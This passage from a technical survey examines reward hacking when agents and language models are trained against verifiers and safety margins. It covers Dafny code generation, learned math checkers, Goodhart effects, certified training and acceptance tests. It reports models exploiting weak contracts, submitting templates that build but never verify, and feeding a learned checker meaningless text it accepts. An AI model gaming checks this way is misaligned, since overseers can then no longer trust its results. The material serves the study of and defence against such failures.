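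In some experiments, language models that write programs have been trained at scale on a verifier's results. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a contract for each piece of code, stating what the code may assume and what its result must satisfy. A verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to fill in missing code. It practised on 618 tasks, and Tan tested it on 265 others. The reward had three levels:

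- 1 if the program built, meaning Dafny could compile it, and the verifier proved the contract
- 0.1 if the program built but the proof failed
- 0 otherwise, including when the model changed the contract or switched off verification

Training used about 200,000 verifier calls. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. During that fall, the reward on the training tasks rose from 0.595 to 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

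With an average reward of 0.581, the share of programs that verified was between 53.4%, if every failed program built and earned partial credit, and 58.1%, if none did. Partial credit therefore contributed less than 0.05 to the average, and most of the reward came from programs that Dafny had proved correct with respect to their contracts.

The contracts were the larger problem. Tan inspected the model's answers to five test tasks at successive points in training. Some contracts were so weak that a program could satisfy them by returning a constant. Others included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it. The model also increasingly used standard templates that built but did not verify. The check for altered contracts could not catch any of this, because the model had not altered them. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came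 from such shortcuts.

Tan then used another language model to rate 2,334 tasks from a wider collection on difficulty, how faithfully the contract expressed the task, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Based on these ratings, Tan kept 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on those tasks, the test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The new tasks came from more sources and used a different answer format, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was spurious.

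The final reward of 0.097 is also ambiguous. If the values of the three reward levels were unchanged, it could mean that 9.7% of the programs verified and the rest failed to build, or that 97% built and none verified.

Partial credit for submissions that build but don't verify can encourage a model to give up on hard proofs. Suppose these submissions score 0.1 and verified ones score 1. The model can submit a template that always builds but never verifies, or attempt a real solution that verifies with probability p and otherwise fails to build. The attempt scores p on average, so the template scores higher if p is below 0.1.

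A third run used a model with 30 billion parameters, which could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times. On the test tasks, the share of attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. A program has to build before it can verify, so ordinary progress would produce some of this gap. The model rarely repaired a failed proof. In the test runs that Tan logged, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In the training logs, the model went on to make empty or almost empty edits in more than half the runs that failed at first.

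Tan's abstract reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward for one attempt, and 31.1% is the share of tasks that the larger model verified within four attempts. So the difference doesn't show how much the error messages helped. Tan also didn't train a model rewarded only for complete proofs, so the experiments can't show whether the 0.1 credit did more good than harm.

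Partial credit based on safety margins can reward the wrong behaviour more directly. As shown earlier, an agent rewarded with its margin at every step may prefer a long safe stretch that ends in a violation to a run that stays safe by a narrow margin throughout. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner avoid this by basing the reward on changes in the margin of the run so far.

Once the agent breaks a rule that must always hold, its safety margin may stop changing, so the agent gains nothing by returning to safety. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step the agent spends in violation.

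### Answers that fool a learned checker

Tan's model had to exploit weak contracts because Dafny accepts only what it can prove. A neural network checker, by contrast, can accept answers without proof. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied programs that mark answers to mathematics problems by comparing them with a reference answer. Researchers in that field also call these programs verifiers, although the programs do not prove anything.

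The usual checkers apply hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer was written in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues therefore used a small language model to recheck rejected answers, and used the combined result as the reward for training another language model, the policy.

At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o, a larger model, judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. They did not use these judgments in the reward.

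| Source of the reward | Best average score on mathematics tests | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | close throughout |
| Rules plus an untrained checking model | 57.3 | close throughout |
| Rules plus a checking model trained for the job | 55.6 | lost after about 450 iterations |

With the trained checking model, the reward jumped after about 450 training iterations. The judge's scores showed no such improvement and fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to submit isolated symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checking model often accepted.

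On a fixed set of answers, this checking model did better than the untrained one. It recognised 62% of the correct answers instead of 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it was easier to fool. One type of misleading text succeeded in 35% of tests, compared with about 22% before training. So a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it will resist a policy that gains from its mistakes.

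The untrained checking model also failed many of these tests, even though the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was not capable enough to do so. If so, a checker that works with one agent may fail with a stronger one.

The judge is also a language model. It agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 answers, but that comparison did not focus on the strange answers that appear late in training. Still, the policy's accuracy on mathematics tests also collapsed, which supports the judge's verdict.

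Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a checker that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The checker's rewards stayed within 0.004 of the judge's throughout training. The team suggests that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

The learned look-ahead margins described earlier also come from neural networks, so an agent rewarded with them can raise its score by reaching states where the network overestimates the margin.

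A sound verifier rules out false proofs, but the margin it computes can still improve without the policy becoming safer. This happens, for example, when Wang and Zhu's system finds a program that is only easier to analyse.

### When a higher score means more violations

Even an accurate margin for a well-chosen specification can rank policies in the wrong order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This happens with a safety margin when one policy has a higher average margin than another but satisfies the property less often.

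Suppose one policy always finishes with a margin of 5, a cautious one always finishes with 1, and an unsafe one always finishes with −5. A fourth policy chooses at random at the start of each run, following the first policy with probability 80% and the unsafe one with probability 20%. Its average margin is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which is higher than the cautious policy's 1. But it violates the property in a fifth of its runs, while the cautious policy never does.

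The same construction works much more generally. On a scale from the worst policy to the best, the cautious policy is 60% of the way up by margin and 100% by how often it satisfies the property. A mixture that uses the best policy between 60% and 100% of the time, and the worst policy otherwise, has a higher margin than the cautious policy but satisfies the property less often. To rule out such mixtures, both measures must put every policy at the same point on the scale.

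Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for policies that choose each action using only the current state. If two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, then either both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A margin computed over a trajectory meets that last assumption only if the state includes enough of the past to compute it.

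The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted to those with nearly the best score, or to those that are almost deterministic. A second theorem covers finite sets of policies, for which there is always some unhackable reward that isn't equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem. The vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on one line.

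Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A reward for only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on the rest of the reward.

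These results don't mean that training will produce an unsafe policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that would never arise in training. In the coin example, the policy with the highest margin is safe.

A safety margin capped at zero is still hackable. Suppose one policy breaks a rule by 10 metres in 1% of runs, and another breaks it by 1 metre in 5% of runs. Their average capped margins are −0.1 and −0.05, so the policy that breaks the rule five times as often scores higher. But if some policy never breaks the rule, the maximum score is zero, and only policies that break the rule with probability zero can reach it. The best-scoring policy is then safe, as long as the capped margin is the whole reward. Adding a task reward brings back the problem of how to weight the two.

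*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a definition of reward hacking that captures realistic cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers stand-in rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a stand-in counts as hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A capped margin on its own would not count as hackable if a policy without violations exists.

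Krsmanović and Finkbeiner proved that, under certain conditions, every policy with the highest expected return satisfies its specification with probability one. In their method, a run that violates the specification can't score above zero, not counting an amount fixed by the starting state. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, runs have a limited length, the agent has finitely many actions, and nearly every starting state allows a run with a positive score. From those states, the agent can choose a run that scores above zero, which must satisfy the specification.

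Chance breaks this argument. Suppose gusts of wind affect the outcome, and the agent can choose between two policies:

| Policy | Margin | Average margin | Runs that satisfy the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | always 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Bold | 5 in 90% of runs, −1 in the rest | 4.4 | 90% |

The bold policy scores more than four times as high, although it fails in a tenth of its runs. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this problem and prove a weaker guarantee for such settings, which is that the probability of satisfying the specification is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. If that maximum is 5 and there are no discounts or extra penalties, the guarantee is 88% for the bold policy and 20% for the cautious one. Comparing the two policies by this guarantee would favour the less safe one.

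### How training passes its best point

A policy may first become safer and then less safe as its score rises. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this pattern occurs in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true goal, and trained policies on various mixtures of the two.

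As training pressure increased, the true reward eventually fell below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on a particular badly designed reward. The figure doesn't estimate the risk with safety margins, because the experiments used random rewards and an engineer's margin isn't random.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Suppose two numbers describe a policy: how carefully it drives near obstacles (x, at most 1) and how many detours it makes (y, at most 5). The training score is x + 2y, while the true value is 3x − y because detours waste time.

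Both x and y start at zero. Training first raises x to 1 and y to 2, because the score grows fastest in that direction. The score reaches 5, and the true value rises from 0 to 1. Now x is at its limit, so the policy can't become more careful and the score can grow only through more detours. When y reaches 5, the score has risen from 5 to 11, but the true value has fallen from 1 to −2.

In a real problem, the policy has many more dimensions, one for each combination of state and action. Training still runs into limits and has to change direction each time. The true value is more likely to fall after such a turn if the two rewards differ greatly.

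None of these experiments rewarded an agent with a safety margin. The closest evidence comes from Qian and Mitsch's agent with the rescaled margin and two of the robots in Singh and Saha's 2025 comparison, which, as described earlier, trained on a margin and still broke their specifications. But these agents may simply have failed to learn the task. To show that they became less safe as their scores rose, researchers would have to count violations throughout training and compare the counts with the rewards.

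### Changing the reward, checking it and stopping early

Giving credit only for full satisfaction removes the incentive to settle for an easy part of the task, but it can also leave a learner with nothing to learn from. Tan's first model wrote eight answers to each task, and the algorithm learned only from differences between their rewards. If each answer has a 1% chance of verifying, all eight receive the same reward about 92% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if the chance is 50%.

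All-or-nothing credit is therefore most useful when the agent already succeeds some of the time, as it does in Adalat and Belardinelli's Frozen Lake task but not in Acrobot. But it doesn't prevent vacuous success, and a program that exploits a weak contract still earns full credit.

Vacuity checks address part of that gap. An engineer can apply Bacchiani's test after training and, if a requirement played no role, add starting states in which that requirement matters. For the delivery vehicle, these states might put an obstacle 4 metres ahead. The test can't find a requirement that is missing from the formula, such as the one against touching the obstacle.

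An engineer can find such gaps by withholding some properties from the reward and measuring them separately. For example, the vehicle might train on the speed rule while a program counts collisions. Huang and colleagues used an independent judge in this way and found a failure that the training reward did not show. This is evidence that a separate measure can detect the problem, though their judge was a language model and not a formal property.

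The separate measure must not share the reward's weaknesses. Tan's test tasks were new to the model, but some had the same kinds of weak contracts as the training tasks, so a high test reward did not reveal the shortcuts. A withheld property also becomes less useful if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between policies, because they may choose one that passes for reasons unrelated to safety.

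Early stopping limits how far training can exploit a flawed reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for when the engineer can bound how much the true reward might differ from the training reward. They treat the two rewards as vectors with an angle θ between them. Training should stop when the score's growth per unit of change in the policy's behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the training reward vector.

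In the example with detours, the arrows are (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the angle between them is about 82°. The first arrow is 2.24 long, so the threshold is 2.21. The score grows at a rate of 2.24 until only detours can increase it, and then the rate drops to 2. This is below the threshold, so training stops where the true value is highest. But if the engineer assumes the angle is at most 60°, the threshold is 1.94. A rate of 2 is above that, so training continues until the true value has fallen to −2.

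In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also stopped many runs that would have continued to improve, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The experiments supplied the correct angle, which an engineer would have to estimate. The rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

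A simpler approach is to keep the checkpoint that does best on a separate measure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this would have avoided the collapse, but the best checkpoint from that run scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained with rules alone. In Tan's first run, the best checkpoint on the test tasks came shortly before the end, long after the model had begun to settle into short, repetitive answers.

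## Whether a verifier used in training can still certify the result

A verifier used in training can still certify the final policy if it gives a sound proof about fixed weights, because that proof is valid however the policy was found. Training does weaken the verifier's result if it is an estimate based on samples or on a learned model. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to fool the program that marked its answers, which suggests that training against a check can make it unreliable as a test. Engineers who rely on estimates should therefore hold the acceptance test back until training ends.

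### Proofs under selection

The earlier proof shows that a network braking at v − d/4 always brakes at 3 m/s² or more at distances of 20 to 28 metres from the line and speeds of 10 to 12 m/s. The proof uses only the network's weights and this range of inputs, so it holds whether an engineer chose the coefficient of 1/4 by hand or a training program found it after trying a thousand others.

Yang and colleagues could use the same verifier to guide Reintrainer's penalties and to decide when to accept the policy. If the verifier is sound, the final proof is as valid after many failed checks as it would be on the first attempt.

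### Estimates under selection

Suppose training produces 500 candidate policies, of which 10 are safe. A test passes every safe policy and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. On average, 4.9 of the 490 unsafe policies pass along with the 10 safe ones, so about a third of the policies that pass are unsafe. A pass is stronger evidence of safety when more of the candidates are safe. If half had been safe, only about 1% of those that passed would have been unsafe.

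A test with this error rate could run the policy on 459 random states and pass it if no violation appears. A policy that breaks the rule in 1% of the region passes with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. If a single policy is chosen before the states are drawn, a pass gives 99% confidence that it breaks the rule in less than 1% of the region. But if 490 policies each break the rule in 1% of the region, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

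An engineer can correct for the number of candidate policies. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of 500 policies below 1%, the test must have at most a 0.002% chance of wrongly passing each one. This takes about 1,077 states per policy, little more than twice as many as before, provided that the engineer draws new states for each policy.

Training on the test's result can do more damage than picking from independent candidates. An independent candidate passes wrongly only by luck, whereas training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction improves its result. If the test reuses the same 459 states, the network can learn to obey the rule in those states and break it elsewhere. The table shows what happens if this raises the share of unsafe policies that pass to 20%, along with some other cases:

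| Test | Safe policies that pass | Unsafe policies that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled test of independent candidates | 10 | 4.9 | 33% |
| The same test after training on its result | 10 | 98 | 91% |
| Independent candidates, tested again on fresh samples | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Independent candidates, tested again with the same systematic flaw | 10 | 4.9 | 33% |
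| Sound verifier that can prove only 4 of the safe policies | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Fresh samples help because a policy can't have adapted to states that nobody had drawn yet. They don't help with a systematic flaw, which recurs every time the test is repeated. If a simulator gives a car better brakes than the real one has, every new run in that simulator is wrong in the same way. Similarly, a learned checker that accepts a certain kind of nonsense will keep accepting it.

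An experiment in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives some idea of how misleading a learned model can be. The paper's system, CAROL, trains a policy together with a model of its environment. It calculates a lower bound on the reward the policy would earn in that model under the most harmful small sensor errors. Training raises this bound, so the policy could gain by exploiting the model's mistakes.

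To compare CAROL fairly with other methods, the team also trained five separate models on data from other policies. The limits calculated with these models were "slightly worse yet comparable", so the policies had not simply adapted to the errors of one model. But all five models could still be wrong about the same states, especially those that only a well-trained policy reaches.

CAROL's guarantee is explicitly probabilistic. The theorem behind it subtracts an allowance for sampling and another for model error, which is

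(1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) · C.

Here δ is the probability that the model's error in one step exceeds a stated size, T is the number of steps, and C is a constant. The experiments use δ = 0.1, which makes the allowance 65% of C after 10 steps and 88% after 20.

Some statistical guarantees account for the search over policies during training. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a probability distribution over policies, and it weakens as training moves that distribution further from a reference distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) reports such bounds throughout training. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the bounds became informative within 100,000 steps, then tightened as the policy improved and widened when its performance fluctuated. These bounds concern average performance, so they can't show that a policy never enters an unsafe state.

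### What a sound proof assumes

A sound proof is useful only if the formula expresses the right property, the environment model matches the world, the verifier's code is correct, and nobody has changed the weights since the proof. Training can't make a valid proof invalid, but it can find policies that pass because one of these assumptions is false. For example, the language model that satisfied weak Dafny contracts with trivial programs passed because the contracts didn't express the right property.

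Training can also push an agent to the limit of what its model allows, leaving no margin for errors in the model. Suppose the stop-line agent gets more reward for arriving sooner, and its model assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s². It learns to brake as late as the proof allows, which is 40 metres from the line at 20 m/s. If the real brakes deliver only 4.8 m/s², the car needs 41.7 metres and crosses the line. A less optimised policy might have braked earlier and stayed safe by luck.

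A proof that also covers weaker brakes would prevent this but would require earlier braking. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods for verifying learned policies assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. They list as an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the closed loop, or a whole set of possible environments.

The verifier may also contain bugs. If a bug makes it accept 1% of unsafe policies, it is no better than the sampled test in the example, and running it again repeats the mistake. Checking the final policy with a second verifier, written by other people, would catch many such errors. Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the real software when the margin is close to zero.

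Small changes to the weights can also invalidate a proof. If further training changes the braking network's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.26, its lowest braking rate falls from 3 to 2.72 m/s², and the rule that the verifier proved no longer holds. Compressing the network to fit a smaller computer can have the same effect, so the engineer has to repeat the proof on the version that will run in the car. The proof also has to account for any randomness in how that version chooses actions. CAROL's policies, for example, act randomly during training but not during evaluation, so the certificates apply only to the version without randomness.

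### Policies that are easy to bound

Loose bounds don't make a proof wrong. But an agent trained to improve them may come to prefer a policy that is easy to analyse over one that performs better. For example, suppose the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more in the same region as before, and the verifier uses interval bounds:

| Policy | True lowest braking rate | Lowest rate that interval bounds guarantee |
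|---|---|---|
| Brake at v − d/5, up to 5 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |
| Always brake at 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Both policies obey the rule, and the first does so with a larger margin. But training on the guaranteed rate favours the second, because it ignores its inputs and so gives the verifier nothing to overestimate. Starting 28 metres from the line at 10 m/s, the second policy stops the car 15.5 metres short. The first brakes more gently as the car slows and lets it roll up to the line.

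*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives the conditions under which interval bounds are exact. These conditions severely restrict the weights, which helps explain why networks trained with interval bounds lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Training a policy to have tight bounds can also leave its performance almost unchanged. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) compares two policies for a simulated unicycle, one trained with a weight of 4 on tight bounds and the other with a weight of 0.05. The two drove almost identically, but a fast verifier calculated much tighter bounds for the policy trained with the larger weight.

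Tight bounds can also extend a proof beyond the steps calculated. In another result from the same work, the set of states calculated for step 22 contained the set calculated for step 23. The system therefore cannot leave that set once it has entered it, so the proof covers all later time.

If bounds are too loose, learning can stop. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, trained controllers directly on the output of a verifier that calculates which states a system can reach. In their cruise-control task, a car had to brake to avoid the unsafe region and then accelerate towards its goal. This requires a controller whose output changes quickly with the state, which makes it hard to bound.

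The verifier's errors could become so large that small changes to the neural network made no difference to the calculated set, which left the learner without guidance. To avoid this, the team used a neural network for the first six steps and a linear controller, which is easier to analyse, for the rest.

### The certified-training paradox

These problems suggest training with the tightest bounds one can afford. Experiments with image classifiers have often found the opposite. In certified training, a program adjusts a classifier so that a verifier can prove, for as many images as possible, that no small change to the pixels alters the answer. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network to recognise handwritten digits with five methods of calculating bounds:

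| Method used in training | Tightness score | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score measures how much each method can prove about a network that had no certified training. The loosest method gave the best result here and in four of five other combinations of network and image dataset.

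A method whose bounds are always tighter than another's certifies every image that the other certifies for the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with the tighter method. They attribute the paradox to the search for good weights, which tighter bounds make harder in two ways.

A verifier's bounds can jump even when training barely changes the network. Take a network with a single unit that calculates max(0, x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For any w up to 1, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is between −1 and 0, but it equals w when w is between 0 and 1, so it drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.1, the gradient of the bound favors increasing w, although decreasing w to just below zero would raise the bound to 1, the true minimum.

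The other problem is sensitivity, or how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. When training shifts the first layer's weights along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ bounds change as ratios of polynomials, with an upper limit of 60,000 on their degree in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Such curves can have many peaks where a learner gets stuck.

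Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this explanation by smoothing the score. They averaged it over many slightly altered copies of the network, which removes the jumps and flattens small peaks. One of their methods, PGPE, comes from reinforcement learning and, like Wang and Zhu's VEL, relies on random shifts of the weights instead of a gradient from the verifier. The table gives the share of images certified, with DeepPoly, a method mathematically identical to CROWN, supplying the tight bounds:

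| Images and largest pixel change | Interval bounds, ordinary training | Tight bounds, ordinary training | Interval bounds, PGPE | Tight bounds, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Objects, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| Objects, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, tight bounds did better than interval bounds in all four settings, which supports the explanation. But they did better than ordinary training with interval bounds only when the pixel changes were small. PGPE also takes a lot of compute, since each update evaluated 256 altered networks. Another form of smoothing ran up to 40 times faster and worked on larger networks, though the tight bounds still took too much compute for the largest. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity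 explain the whole paradox.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best methods are still based on interval bounds. They tuned several methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers had claimed.

There seems to be no direct evidence of the paradox in reinforcement learning. CAROL trains with interval bounds and evaluates with the tighter CROWN bounds, but its experiments include no agent trained with CROWN bounds. The closest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a controller for a simulated oscillator with two settings of their verifier. The tighter setting needed about 40 updates of 115 seconds each, and the looser one about 55 updates of 86 seconds. Total time was almost equal, at 4,600 and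 4,730 seconds.

Tighter bounds did not hurt training there and may have helped, although the number of updates varied by about 13 between runs. The controller had only two hidden units, and its training, like PGPE, compared scores for shifted weights instead of using the verifier's gradient. The paradox might still appear with larger policies or ordinary gradient training.

### A cheap margin for training and a sound check for acceptance

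A training signal needs to guide the search, but it doesn't have to prove anything. Some of the strongest training methods for image classifiers use unsound signals. SABR, for example, calculates interval bounds for only a small box inside the region of permitted changes, so it can miss violations elsewhere in the region. This doesn't invalidate the final result, because a separate, complete verifier decides which images count as certified. Kaulen and colleagues similarly tune with a verifier that takes less compute and use a complete one only for the final evaluation.

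The oscillator experiment shows why a trained controller needs a separate check before it is accepted, even when its training score comes from a sound calculation. One training score measured how far the calculated set of states overlapped the goal. The calculated set is larger than the true one, so an overlap doesn't prove that any run reaches the goal. After training, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the starting states into smaller groups and verified each separately. The controller trained on this score reached the goal safely in all 500 simulated runs, but the verifier could confirm that it would do so from only 60% of the starting region.

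For a policy such as the braking network, an engineer can train on a sampled violating fraction or an interval bound, then freeze the weights and run a sound verifier on the exact network that will control the car. The faster score can also reduce the number of candidates that need a proof. In the example with 500 candidates, about 15 pass the sampled test. Marchesini and colleagues measured an average of 157 seconds per proof for their formal verifier. At that rate, checking those 15 and rejecting the unsafe third takes 39 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours to check all 500.

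If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer can train on it and check the new policy with the same verifier, repeating this as often as necessary. If only a statistical test is feasible, each new attempt needs fresh samples, and the stated confidence must account for all earlier attempts.
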